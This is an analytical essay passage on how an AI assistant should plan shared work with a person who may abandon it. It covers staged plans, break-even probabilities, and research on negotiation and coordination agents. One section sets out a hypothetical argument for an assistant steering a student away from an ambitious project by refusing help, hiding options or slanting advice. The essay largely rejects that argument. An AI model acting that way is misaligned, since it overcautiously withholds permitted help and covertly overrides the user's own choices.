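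Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025) keep the basic idea in *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, and let a person's stubbornness vary over time. Their robot leads by default but follows when the person wants a different path and their stubbornness passes a threshold. They collected feedback from twenty people, and in simulations the method improved performance. Letting stubbornness vary suits an owner who is flexible in a quiet month but stubborn before a tax deadline.

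### An agent that matched its partners' reliability

HERB could see at once whether its partner was pushing the same way, but when an agent makes agreements with people, they may accept a plan and then not carry it out. Gal, Kraus and colleagues (2011), in *An Adaptive Agent for Negotiating with People in Different Cultures*, built a program called PURB for this situation and tested it on 209 students in Lebanon and the United States.

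The students played a board game in which each player needed chips of the right colours to cross to a goal square. Reaching the goal earned 100 points and each leftover chip earned 5, so players gained by trading but also by keeping chips they had promised. After agreeing on an exchange, both players chose simultaneously what to send, and either could send less than promised or nothing. The students thought they were playing another person, and they received a fixed fee whatever their score.

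PURB tracked its partner's helpfulness, which was the share of proposals in which the partner offered more chips than they asked for, and reliability, which was the share of promised chips the partner delivered. After each exchange, it updated both and rated each as low, medium or high. If the partner's reliability was high, PURB sent everything it had promised, and if it was low, PURB sent nothing. If it was medium, PURB's choice depended on which player needed the other's chips. PURB also gave more weight to the partner's score when the partner seemed cooperative. It always honoured the first agreement in full, because it had no evidence yet and earlier research suggested that a breach at the start does lasting damage.

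In the results below, reliability is the share of the promised benefit that a player delivered.

| | Lebanon | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the students | 92% | 65% |
| Reliability of PURB | 98% | 62% |
| Average score of the students | 180 | 146 |
| Average score of PURB | 159 | 170 |

PURB adapted to both groups without any information about where its partners lived. Averaged over both countries, it scored about as well as the students, 165 against 162, but it did clearly better than them in one country and clearly worse in the other.

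Gal and colleagues attribute the loss in Lebanon to PURB's coarse reliability bands. The Lebanese students delivered about 95% of what they had promised when they could reach the goal alone or when each player needed the other, but only 87% when they alone needed help. PURB treated them all as highly reliable and delivered 99% of what it had promised to the students who delivered 87%. It also accepted deals that favoured the students, worth an average of 127 points to them and 118 to itself when each player needed the other. This was partly a misjudgement and partly the generosity towards cooperative partners that its designers had built in.

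The same bands would be nearly useless for the bookkeeping decision, because an assistant needs its finest distinctions near the probability where its choice changes, which here is 62%. PURB's middle band runs from one third to two thirds, so an owner with a 40% chance of finishing would look the same as one with a 65% chance.

Matching the partner's reliability is also the wrong response in a stag hunt. PURB delivered 62% of what it owed when its partner was 65% reliable, which makes some sense in a game where each side profits by holding back. But if the owner has a 65% chance of finishing, the assistant should do all of its part, because a system it has built only 65% of the way is no use to either of them.

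A generous first offer can also be misleading. Before the students had seen anything of PURB, the Americans offered it deals worth 138 points on average and the Lebanese offered deals worth 99, yet the Americans were much less likely to deliver. Gal and colleagues suggest that some of them could be generous because they didn't intend to send all the chips. Similarly, an owner who promises three years of sorted receipts by Friday may be less likely to deliver than one who promises a month's worth.

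*Agent Decision-Making in Open Mixed Networks* (Gal, Grosz and colleagues, 2010) had already used this family of games to show that agents that learn people's social traits can outperform agents that play equilibrium strategies. People also cooperated more when they played on the board than when they saw the same choices as a table of payoffs. This is another reason to base an assistant's prior on how people behave when doing something like the actual job.

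It is less clear how similar those people need to be. In *Learning Human Negotiation Behavior Across Cultures*, Haim, Gal and colleagues added students from Israel, who kept 55% of their commitments, and trained models to predict who would honour an agreement. A model trained only on Lebanese data was right 97.5% of the time, one trained only on American data 85.7%, and one trained on both 87.3%. For predicting whether people would accept an offer, pooling the data cut accuracy from about 74% in each country to 66%.

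A model that always predicted a kept promise would also have been right most of the time, so the Lebanese figure is less impressive than it looks. But a prior set midway between 65% and 92% would have been wrong for both groups. The students in each country came from only one or two universities, so the differences may reflect those universities as much as nationality. For the bookkeeping assistant, the most relevant group is probably owners of similar firms who took on a similar replacement.

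In all three countries, the best predictions of reliability used the two players' current scores, the scores each would have after the exchange, and a record of past reliability that gave 70% of the weight to the latest agreement. A partner with a perfect record who broke one agreement completely would drop to 0.3, then return to 0.79 after keeping the next. That weighting may suit a game of a few rounds, but in a twelve-week project the assistant's estimate would swing sharply whenever the partner had a busy week.

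### What asking is worth

Watching an owner takes time, and the assistant may have to choose before it has seen much. It can also ask her a question. The value of asking is the expected payoff of deciding after she answers minus the expected payoff of deciding now.

In the example with steady and erratic owners, the assistant's best choice without further information is to repair the spreadsheets, which is worth 63. If it could learn which kind of owner it has, it would build the replacement for a steady one, which is worth 20 + 70 × 0.9 = 83, and repair the spreadsheets for an erratic one, which is worth 60 + 5 × 0.3 = 61.5. The two kinds of owner are equally likely, so the expected payoff would rise to (83 + 61.5)/2 = 72.25. Perfect information about the owner's type is therefore worth 72.25 − 63 = 9.25, and a question about it can't be worth more than that.

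Real answers are worth less, because both kinds of owner can say yes. The rates in this table are invented, but they show how much the choice of question matters.

| Question | Steady owners who say yes | Erratic owners who say yes | Expected payoff after asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Will you see this through?" | 95% | 70% | 64.6 | 1.6 |
| "Have you set aside an hour every Friday?" | 85% | 25% | 68.3 | 5.3 |
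| A perfect test | 100% | 0% | 72.25 | 9.25 |

If an interruption is as bad for the owner as losing 2 units, the assistant should ask about Fridays and skip the general question. The general question reveals little about her, but it may still be worth asking because a promise can make her more likely to follow through.

A question is useful only if some answer would change the decision. Suppose steady owners finished 90% of the time and erratic ones 70%. Both rates exceed the threshold, so the assistant should build the replacement either way, and finding out which kind of owner she is would only waste her time.

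Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, built this principle into a drone for search and rescue. The drone receives a spoken order, such as to take medicine to an injured person, and may not know which box holds the medicine or whether it can fly through some smoke. It first works out which routes would be best under each combination of answers, and ignores any obstacle that makes no difference to the choice. It then looks for the cheapest way to question the operator:

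V(s) = the minimum over U of [λ₁ + λ₂|U| + the expected value of V after the answers]

Here *s* is the information the drone has, V(s) is the lowest expected cost of finding out the rest, and U is the set of obstacles it asks about next. Each interruption adds λ₁ (10 in the simulations) to the cost, and each obstacle in the question adds λ₂ (1). V is zero once only one route remains. Asking about two obstacles together therefore adds 12, while asking about them separately adds 22, so the drone has good reason to combine its questions unless the first answer is likely to make the second unnecessary.

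In tests with a real drone, asking about everything took an average of 2.7 questions per task, and asking selectively took 1.3. Both methods succeeded every time. When the drone never asked, it succeeded in a third of the tasks and failed the others mostly by going to the wrong box. The tests used only three different orders, all in one room, so the perfect scores are weak evidence about harder cases.

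The drone's operator could see whether smoke blocked a path, but an owner who says how busy she will be in week nine is making a forecast that may be wrong. So the assistant should prefer questions about things she already knows, such as whether she still has last year's bank statements.

Language-model agents can decide whether to ask a question in much the same way. *From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that lists the assumptions behind its possible next moves and scores each move as likelihood × gain − cost. Sending a message is one of the moves, so the agent asks only when asking scores higher than continuing the task. In simulated household tasks with an older model, GPT-4o mini, it needed 43 steps and 1.7 messages on average, while four rival agents needed 47 to 64 steps and 6 to 10 messages. Twelve people who worked with it preferred it to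 a version that sent a message before every action, which they found disruptive, and to one that never sent any, which left them unsure what it was trying to do. However, the language model estimates the likelihoods itself, so a model that expects too much of people would also ask too few questions about them.

Sometimes an agent can learn enough about a partner by watching them. In the second half of their study, Fang and colleagues had a robot infer from a person's position and direction which task they were heading for. The robot changed its target only when it was at least 50% confident in its inference and was not close to finishing a task. If it reached a two-person task first, it waited up to five seconds before reconsidering. In the physical tests, this approach cut the total time by about a quarter compared with a robot that ignored the person's intentions. A similar rule about changing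 targets could keep the bookkeeping assistant from overreacting the way the models did in Maini and colleagues' number game.

### Training with simulated partners

HERB and PURB relied on a few traits their designers chose by hand. Since then, many researchers have trained agents alongside many simulated partners, hoping the agents will cooperate with people they have never met. The usual test is Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen and must divide the work of making soup.

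In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They trained several agents to play with copies of themselves in randomly generated kitchens, and saved each at an early, middle and late stage of training so that the collection included both clumsy and good partners. They then trained a new agent to work with all of them. It also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's moves.

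When 73 people played a short game with each agent, the new agent scored higher than the five others, although it had never practised in the test kitchens. People also rated it the most adaptable. Nobody had programmed it to estimate skill, but the researchers could predict from its internal state how well trained a simulated partner was, and the predictions grew more accurate as the game went on. For human partners, the predictions loosely matched how much experience they said they had.

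The agent also relied more on skilled partners than on weak ones. In one situation it was holding an onion and could put it in either of two pots. It used the nearest pot when its partner was skilled, counting on the partner to bring another onion. With a weak partner, it more often used the onion to fill the other pot, which guaranteed at least one soup. This is a small version of the bookkeeping assistant's choice, and the agent learned it from practice without being given a break-even formula.

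The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) works out during play which type of partner it has and adjusts its strategy accordingly. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, trained an agent to steer its teammates, much as HERB tried to. The agent compares its team's recent moves with those of simulated teams with known scores, and during training it received a bonus whenever its team's moves became more like those of the higher-scoring teams. It outperformed competing methods, including in a study where 30 people played in teams of two humans and one AI.

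*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) instead exposed an agent to deliberately poor partners, and the agent then worked well with 40 people. Still, scores with people were generally lower than scores between AI agents, because the people varied so much in experience. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that an agent's adaptability depends on how varied its practice partners and kitchens are. Their agent was also better at judging a partner's general skill than at predicting that partner's next action.

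The larger gap for the bookkeeping assistant is that these partners stay until the end of the game. In the study of deliberately poor partners, each game with a person lasted 60 seconds. An agent can learn from such practice that a partner is slow or inexperienced, but it never encounters one who works well for six weeks and then disappears.

Developers who train assistants for office work often have language models play the user, and these simulated users seem to be too easy to work with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people, gave more information at the start, and objected less often when something went wrong. These differences could change how often the assistant succeeded. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators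 for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) examines how the choice of simulator affects an assistant's later work with people, and notes that most such training still relies on role-playing models.

An assistant that has practised only with such users could begin its first real job with a prior that is much too high. Suppose 95% of simulated owners finish a replacement but only 55% of real ones do. The assistant would expect the replacement to be worth 86.5, when it is really worth 58.5, less than the repair's 62.75. A developer could reduce the error by adding simulated owners who miss weeks and come back, and others who stop without notice, at the rates found in records of real projects. The developer would still have to check the result with real owners over a period long enough for some of them to give up.

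## Dividing a plan into stages to limit the loss

So far the assistant has had to choose between replacing the bookkeeping system and repairing the spreadsheets. It can also divide the replacement into stages so that the firm has something useful even if the owner stops early. Dividing a hard task can help an owner with present bias finish it, and it also limits what the firm loses if she doesn't.

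### A first stage that is useful by itself

Suppose again that the owner has a 95% chance of continuing each week. She has an 81% chance of lasting four weeks (0.95 to the fourth power) and a 54% chance of lasting all twelve. That leaves a 19% chance that she stops in the first four weeks and a 27% chance that she stops later.

In the original plan, the assistant starts moving records at once, so they are split between two systems from the first week. In the staged plan, the assistant spends the first four weeks sorting receipts and correcting old entries, and moves nothing until week five. If the owner stops before then, the firm still has a single set of books, somewhat tidier than before. Suppose this is worth 50, less than the 60 from a repair, because some of the preparation was for a system the firm never adopted.

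| Plan | She stops in weeks 1–4 (19%) | She stops in weeks 5–12 (27%) | She finishes (54%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the system at once | 20 | 20 | 90 | 57.8 |
| Repair the spreadsheets | 60 | 60 | 65 | 62.7 |
| Replace the system in stages | 50 | 20 | 90 | 63.4 |

The three expected payoffs are:

Replace at once: 0.540 × 90 + 0.460 × 20 = 48.6 + 9.2 = 57.8

Repair: 0.540 × 65 + 0.460 × 60 = 35.1 + 27.6 = 62.7

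Replace in stages: 0.540 × 90 + 0.185 × 50 + 0.274 × 20 = 48.6 + 9.3 + 5.5 = 63.4

The staged plan is now the best choice, although the owner is no more reliable than before. It beats the repair by less than a point, and it stays ahead only if an early stop leaves the firm with at least 46 and staging doesn't slow the work down. One extra week would lower the plan's expected payoff by almost two points, making the repair the better choice again.

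An owner who completes the first stage is also probably more reliable than average. In the earlier example, half of all owners have a 99% chance of continuing each week and the other half have a 91% chance. About 60% of all owners would finish a twelve-week plan, but 73% of those still sending receipts after week four would finish. If every owner had a 95% chance of continuing each week, that 73% would be 66%. With the two kinds of owner, the staged plan is worth 67.6 and the repair 63.0.

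Easy early deliveries are weak evidence that people will complete the hardest task if it comes later, so the assistant should include a sample of that task in the first stage, perhaps one month of the unexplained payments.

### Starting small

*Starting Small and Renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) study a similar idea in partnerships where neither side knows whether the other is trustworthy. The two partners jointly decide how much is at stake, and each chooses over time whether to cooperate or betray. In the most efficient equilibria, they generally begin with low stakes and raise them over time. Untrustworthy partners reveal themselves quickly, and two trustworthy partners can reach cooperation however pessimistic they were at the start.

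Starting a joint plan can be worthwhile even when the partner is probably untrustworthy. Suppose an untrustworthy partner would betray the agent in the first stage, causing a loss of 1, while a lasting partnership with a trustworthy one is worth 30. Starting is then worthwhile if the chance that the partner is trustworthy is above 1/31, or about 3%. Risking less in the first stage would lower that threshold.

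The stakes then have to rise, because a partnership that stays small produces little. But if they rise too sharply, an untrustworthy partner can behave well while little is at stake and betray once there is more to gain. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) studied a prisoner's dilemma played twice, in which players could choose how to divide the stakes between the rounds. Players cooperate more when the stakes are larger in the second round than in the first, but not too much larger.

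An owner who wants the new system has no such reason to pretend, so her early behaviour is more reliable evidence than a potential cheat's. But she can still mislead the assistant unintentionally, because in week two she may not know that she will be tired of the work by week nine. With her, the assistant should raise the stakes as she shows that she can do the work, and put off the steps that are hardest to reverse until she has shown it.

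### Experiments with rising stakes

In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested whether gradually rising stakes help groups to coordinate. They put 256 people in Beijing into groups of four. In each round, each player had 20 points and either gave a fixed stake to a joint project or gave nothing. If all four gave, each got back twice the stake. If anyone held back, those who had given lost their stake.

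At any stake, a player who gives can gain as much as they can lose, so giving is worthwhile when the chance that all three others give is above 50%. By this break-even rule, the size of the stake shouldn't matter. The researchers nonetheless compared three ways of reaching a high stake, usually 14 points, which every group faced from round 7 onward.

| Stake in rounds 1–6 | Groups that succeeded in round 7 | In round 12 |
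|---|---|---|
| High from the start | 3 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| 2 points throughout | 6 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Rising from 2 to 12 points | 12 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

In the first round, over 90% of players gave when the stake was 2, compared with 60% when it was high. Just before round 7, about 70% of the groups that started low were succeeding, whether or not their stake had risen. Many of the groups that had stayed at 2 then failed when the stake jumped to 14. The share of their members who gave fell by only about 15 percentage points, but one person holding back was enough to make a group fail. The advantage of a gradual rise over starting high is statistically clear, but its advantage over the sudden jump is less certain (p = 0.06).

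Fewer than one in five groups that failed a round succeeded in the next, perhaps because players learned only that somebody had held back, not how many had contributed. An assistant can do better by telling the owner exactly what is missing.

Ye and colleagues then mixed the players into new groups. Those who had experienced rising stakes were 12 percentage points more likely to give in the first round, but the difference disappeared almost at once when their new partners let them down. Each round was also a separate project with nothing carried over to the next, so the experiment better supports giving a new owner several small jobs before a large one than cutting one large job into pieces.

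Starting small can also waste time on people who were reliable all along. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) had 684 students play a repeated game in which a sender chose how far to trust a receiver, who then returned the trust or kept the gains. In the basic version, a sender who chose not to trust got 24. Low trust gave the sender 32 if the receiver returned it and 20 if not, while high trust gave 56 if the receiver returned it and nothing if not. Some students could choose low, medium or high trust, and others could choose only high trust or none.

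The next table shows how much of the possible joint gain from full cooperation the players achieved.

| Version of the game | Trust could grow gradually | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 33% | 46% |
| Larger loss when let down | 27% | 31% |
| Smaller gain from trust | 38% | 38% |
| Smaller gain, and three of eight receivers always kept everything | 13% | 1% |

Only the differences in the first and last rows are statistically clear. Gradual trust helped where the risk of betrayal was high, because senders who would otherwise have refused to trust anyone were willing to trust a little. In the basic version, most senders with only two choices took the risk, and they reached full cooperation sooner than the cautious ones.

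The bookkeeping figures follow the same pattern. If the owner has a 95% chance of continuing each week, protecting the first four weeks adds 5.6 to the replacement's value. At 99%, it adds only 1.2, which a modest delay would cancel.

Receivers also tended to be more trustworthy when senders had no way of testing them. Kartal and colleagues suggest that receivers may take frequent testing as a sign that the sender doubts their good faith, which may discourage those who would have cooperated anyway. Alternatively, the extra options may have made players think more strategically. An assistant can reduce the risk of seeming to distrust the owner by truthfully explaining that the stages give the firm something useful early, and by not calling the first four weeks a trial.

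### Adding people one at a time

A plan can also start with few people. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) used the weakest-link game, in which the lowest effort in the group limits everyone's payoff. All five groups that started with twelve people fell to the lowest of seven effort levels. Weber also started groups with two people and added others slowly, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule everyone knew.

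In nine of these growing groups, each newcomer saw the lowest effort anyone had made in each earlier round. Three of the nine kept to the highest effort as they grew to twelve people and for at least two rounds at that size. In another two, no one's effort fell below 3 for at least two rounds at full size. Three had collapsed by the time they reached twelve. Growing slowly therefore helped a good deal but was far from reliable.

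Newcomers needed to know the group's history. In three other groups they did not know it, and all three had fallen to the lowest effort by the time they had eight members. Weber describes a separate experiment in which four managers chose how fast to grow their groups, and all four grew them too fast at first. Two then started again more slowly and built groups of twelve with efforts of 6 and 7.

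If the bookkeeping plan also needs the accountant and the clerk, the assistant could begin with the owner alone and bring in the others once her deliveries are regular. It should show them her delivery record when they join. Letting people choose their group may also help. *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) found that small groups could grow into large, efficient ones when members were free to leave and groups were free to merge.

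### Moving first

The assistant can remove the owner's doubt about whether it will do its part by doing that part first. Once it has built a working system, she gains more by supplying the receipts than by holding back.

By moving first, the assistant takes on the risk that the owner would otherwise bear. Its payoff if she stops is still 20, so it still needs her to be more than 62% likely to follow through. Moving first is therefore worthwhile only if it raises her chance of following through above that threshold, for example from 54% to 65%. It may not raise that chance much if the owner already trusted the assistant but has a busy month ahead.

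In trust experiments, the two sides' gains can be very unequal. In the gradual version of Kartal and colleagues' basic game, the senders, who moved first, achieved 8% of their possible gain from full cooperation, while the receivers achieved 77% of theirs. Unlike an owner left with half a bookkeeping system, though, those receivers could profit by keeping what the sender had entrusted to them.

The owner must also be able to see what the assistant has done. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) proves that the advantage of moving first can disappear if the second player observes the move with even slight error. A second player who is already certain what the first will do treats any sign of a different move as an error, so the first player gains nothing by acting differently. Few owners are that certain, but the result is a reason to show the owner a ledger of her own figures that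 she can check, instead of a message that the work is 40% complete.

There is also a theoretical case for moves that are hard to reverse, because they show commitment, but the assistant should choose them carefully. Deleting the old spreadsheets would prove that it is serious but destroy the firm's fallback. Finishing a usable part of the new system would show nearly as much commitment and keep the spreadsheets intact.

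### Agreeing in advance how either side can withdraw

Most contracts bind both sides whatever happens later. A contract could instead list the events that would release them, but there may be too many to list, and one side may be unable to check what the other reports. For example, the assistant can't verify that the owner has had an exceptionally busy month.

*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposes a simpler arrangement for automated agents that negotiate with one another. The contract sets a penalty for each side, and either side can withdraw at any time, for any reason, by paying its penalty to the other. The higher the penalty, the closer the contract comes to being fully binding.

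Both sides can gain from a contract that allows withdrawal for a penalty. Suppose a human bookkeeper and a firm each expect to gain 10 from a job, but there is a 20% chance that another client will offer the bookkeeper a job worth 50 in the same weeks. Under a binding contract, each gets 10. If the bookkeeper can withdraw by paying the firm 20, the bookkeeper expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (50 − 20) = 14, and the firm expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12.

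Under this arrangement, someone who wants to leave may wait in the hope that the other side will leave first and pay the penalty, so some contracts continue even though both sides would be better off ending them. Sandholm and Lesser prove that withdrawal penalties can still raise both sides' expected payoffs, and can make possible some deals that neither side would accept if they were binding. They also suggest penalties that increase with time, so that agents can leave early for a small penalty but can't keep making and breaking the same contract.

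A penalty payment from the owner to her assistant would make little sense. The assistant has no use for the money, and if its developer collected it, the developer would profit from her failures. A fee could also keep her in a plan that no longer suits her. Notice and an orderly handover are better penalties for this pair. During the first four weeks, either could end the plan with a short message. After that, ending it would require the owner to answer one last round of questions and the assistant to put the records back into a single usable set.

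A handover like this could make the staged plan clearly better than the repair. If it raised the value of a late stop from 20 to 35, the staged plan would be worth 67.5 instead of 63.4. If only half of the owners who stopped late cooperated, the plan would still be worth about 65.4. The handover should be short, because an owner who dreads it may stop responding.

### When stages are impossible or harmful

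Some plans have no useful halfway point. A firm can't pay half its staff through a new payroll system if the tax authority requires one return from one system, and a new set of accounts that omits the bank loan may be worse than none. In such cases the assistant can still start with small, separate jobs, as in the experiment by Ye and colleagues, but it has to decide on the large job as a whole.

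Checkpoints also give people an occasion to quit. Suppose the assistant asks the owner after week four whether she wants to go on. If she has a 95% chance of continuing each week, the remaining eight weeks are worth 66.4 on average, while stopping is worth 50. If being asked led more than about 5% of such owners to stop, the staged plan would be worth less than the repair.

However, some of those who quit at the checkpoint would have quit in week nine anyway, and the firm is better off if they leave early. The assistant can get some of that benefit without the risk by reviewing her deliveries itself and continuing unless it finds a reason to ask whether she wants to stop. She should always know that she can stop, but the assistant doesn't need to offer her the choice every month.

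### When to stop midway

At any point, the assistant should compare the result it expects from continuing with what the firm would have if the plan ended now. Work already done matters only if it affects either of these. If the owner has spent thirty hours on receipts, she can't get those hours back whether the plan continues or stops.

Let N be the value of stopping now, L the value if she stops later, F the value of the finished system, and p her chance of completing the remaining work. The assistant should continue if pF + (1 − p)L is greater than N, or equivalently, if p is greater than (N − L)/(F − L). All the values should include the cost of any remaining work.

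At the end of week four, stopping leaves 50, so the threshold is (50 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 43%. An owner who has a 90% chance of continuing each week just reaches it. If an orderly stop in week eight leaves 35 and a later, disorderly one leaves 20, the threshold falls to 15/70, or 21%. A lower chance is enough because the firm has less to fall back on and she has less time left to give up, not because of the effort already spent.

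If the owner has gone silent and the assistant puts her chance of finishing at 15%, continuing is worth 30.5 and an orderly stop is worth 35. The assistant should then stop, even if it has nearly finished its own share. If it puts her chance at 30%, continuing is worth 41, so it should carry on. An assistant may therefore be right to continue a plan it would not start today.

Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents whose plans break partway through. In the model, an agent should repair a plan when the damage is small, make a new one when it is large, and abandon the goal when even a new plan would not be worthwhile. Changing a plan has a further drawback when other people have relied on it, which can justify keeping a repaired plan over a slightly better new one. If an owner has set aside every Friday for receipts,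 giving her a new schedule each time she is late could be worse than the delay. The work is theoretical, and its numerical tests check the model's mathematics, not how people behave. Tewari is at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm.

In the model, dividing a plan into parallel strands as well as successive stages also reduces how much must be rechecked after a failure. If each of twelve steps depends on the one before, a failure at a random step means rechecking 6.5 steps on average, including the failed one. Splitting the steps into three independent strands of four lowers the average to 2.5. The assistant could therefore handle bank statements, supplier invoices and receipts separately, so that it can keep working on two of them while the owner looks for the third.

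## Whose loss counts when the agent is an assistant

An agent that plays a stag hunt for itself has a reason to be cautious, because it loses when its partner drops out. PURB, the negotiating program that held back chips from unreliable partners, was protecting its own score. An assistant doesn't have that reason. If the owner abandons the new bookkeeping system, her firm is left with the split records and the assistant moves on to its next task. So only a loss to her or to someone else can justify the assistant's caution.

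The assistant and the person now have the same aim, but the choice is still hard because people often fail to do what they want to do.

Suppose a student has twelve weeks to write a dissertation on local politics and wants to base it on interviews with twenty councillors. His AI assistant can arrange the appointments, transcribe the recordings and check his analysis, but only he can do the interviews. The safe option is a dissertation based on published council records, which would take him much less effort. He values the interview project at 100 if he finishes it and 20 if he gives up partway, because he would then have little time to do anything else well. He values the records project at 60. The break-even probability of finishing the interview project is therefore (60 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 50%. He has already dropped two ambitious plans, a statistics course and a podcast.

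### Two players with one payoff

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) models this relationship as a game, now called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same payoff, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The state of the world is s, the human's and robot's actions are a_H and a_R, and θ (theta) stands for what the person values. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ and learns more from what the person does. Because the robot receives the same payoff as the person, it gains by finding out what they want. The person may also gain by acting in a way that teaches the robot, even if this is not the quickest way to do the task. For example, the student might spend the first session explaining why the interviews matter to him.

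A follow-up, *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), analyzes when such a robot should let the person overrule it. Suppose the assistant can't tell whether the interview project suits the student. Compared with the safe option, the project is equally likely to be worth 20 more to him or 30 less. Going ahead without consulting him is worth −5 on average, and imposing the safe option is worth 0. If he knows which it is and decides for himself, the average is 10, because the project goes ahead only when it is good for him. If he misjudges it with probability e, the average is 10 − 25e, so letting him decide is better than deciding for him as long as he is wrong less than 40% of the time.

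That is a strong case for deferring to people about what they value. But in this model the student's decision determines what happens, whereas the real student can choose the interviews for good reasons and still stop in week six. An assistance game can include such a person if the assistant's model of him allows for this behavior. An assistant that assumes people always act on their values would wrongly conclude that he never cared about the statistics course or the podcast, and might then stop offering him ambitious work.

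### The argument for steering

Someone who wants the assistant to protect the student from himself could argue as follows:

1. The assistant should do whatever gives him the greatest expected benefit.
2. Its forecast of his follow-through is good enough to act on.
3. He would want it to act on the forecast.
4. Acting on the forecast doesn't change his chance of finishing.

If all four premises hold and the forecast is below 50%, the assistant should steer him to the council records. It could do this by refusing to help with interviews, by leaving them out when it lists his options, or by making them sound harder than they are.

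The first premise depends on who measures the benefit. An assistant that looks only at marks would value an abandoned project at 20. But if the student is thinking of becoming a journalist, ten interviews would teach him something about the job even if the dissertation suffered. If that makes an abandoned project worth 45 to him, the break-even probability falls to 27%.

Others would reject the premise even with the right numbers, because people are entitled to choose their own risks. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good can justify reasoning or pleading with them, but not compelling them. A defender of steering can reply that the assistant compels nobody, since the student is free to interview councillors without it. That is a fair reply if the assistant openly declines to help, but not if it hides an option or slants its advice, because the student then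 believes he made a choice that the assistant made for him.

A better reply is based on present bias. The student is in a different position when he makes the plan in week one than when he has to telephone strangers in week six, so respecting his earlier choice may leave his week-six self with a ruined dissertation. However, if present bias is the problem, he wants to finish whenever he considers the project calmly. That favours smaller steps and earlier deadlines over cancelling the interviews.

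### What two abandoned plans prove

The student's two failures can support quite different forecasts, even though the second premise looks safest for someone with his record. Suppose students like him finish 60% of comparable projects. If the assistant gives that figure the weight of five earlier projects, three of them finished, adding his two failures makes three out of seven, or 43%. If it gives the figure the weight of twenty projects, the total is 12 out of 22, or 55%. These forecasts fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The more students differ, the less weight the figure should get, because a student's own record is then more informative.

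The reasons for the failures also matter. If he left the statistics course because his father was ill, the assistant should probably not count it. The first calculation then gives three out of six, which equals the break-even probability. A podcast has no deadline or examiner, so dropping one is rather weak evidence about whether he will finish a dissertation.

Near the threshold, errors do little harm and steering achieves little, because the two options are worth almost the same. At 43%, the interviews are worth 54.4 on average, only 5.6 less than the safe option. At 10% the difference is 32, so stopping the student would do much more good. But in a case that clear, most students would presumably change their minds if the assistant told them the forecast. Steering does more good than honest advice only when the forecast is right and clearly bad, and the student ignores it.

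Another objection is about fairness. Suppose that, in the university's records, 65% of students without jobs finish such projects and 45% of students with jobs do, and that he works in a café. If the assistant steers 100 working students to the safe option, 55 of them avoid a loss of 40 each, and the other 45, who would have finished, miss a gain of 40 each. The average benefit is 4 per student, but none of the 45 can ever prove that they would have finished.

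The usual reply is that every forecast relies on some group, and that ignoring his job would only place him in the larger group of all students and make the forecast less accurate. This seems right, but it doesn't justify acting on the group's average without telling him, since he may know that the café has given him the term off. Asking him would often settle the matter, and is usually worth the interruption when the estimate is this close to the threshold.

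### Whether he would want the forecast used

The third premise is plausible if he has asked for such help. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes a similar case in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. A user who once asked the model to keep them from ordering sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. Under the Spec, the model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding. Ordering the cake right away would violate the Spec by ignoring the earlier request, and flatly refusing would violate it by giving that request too much weight.

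If the student had said in January, "Don't let me start another big project," the assistant should remind him of it and ask what has changed. Without such a request, it can only guess what he would want. Predicting what he will think afterwards doesn't help much, because that depends mostly on whether he follows through, which the assistant already has to predict. He will be glad of the interviews if he finishes and wish somebody had stopped him if he doesn't.

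### Forecasts that make themselves true

The fourth premise is the weakest. Suppose the student has a 60% chance of finishing if the assistant puts all its effort into the interviews, and a 45% chance if it puts in half and spends the rest on a substitute. An assistant that forecasts 45% will split its effort this way, and 45% of such students will finish, while one that forecasts 60% will put all its effort into the interviews, and 60% will finish. Both forecasts will be accurate, so checking them against results will never show that the first assistant is causing some of the failures it predicts.

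The drop could come from worse support or from how the student interprets that support. If he notices that his assistant has begun collecting council records, he may take this as a judgment of him. Expectations do affect how much people contribute. In Atella-Suri and Kube's experiment, players gave fewer hours because they expected less of group members who might be using AI.

Hearing a forecast of failure can also help a student avoid it. If he learns that similar projects usually collapse when people put off contacting interviewees, he may write to all twenty councillors that evening. The assistant therefore needs to estimate his chance of finishing separately for each action it could take, including telling him its forecast. A developer could get these estimates by randomly varying the assistant's approach in borderline cases, with the students' agreement, and comparing how many finish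 under each approach.

### Failures the assistant sees and successes it misses

An assistant never learns whether the people it steers to the safe option would have finished the ambitious plan, so it can become too cautious even if it starts without bias.

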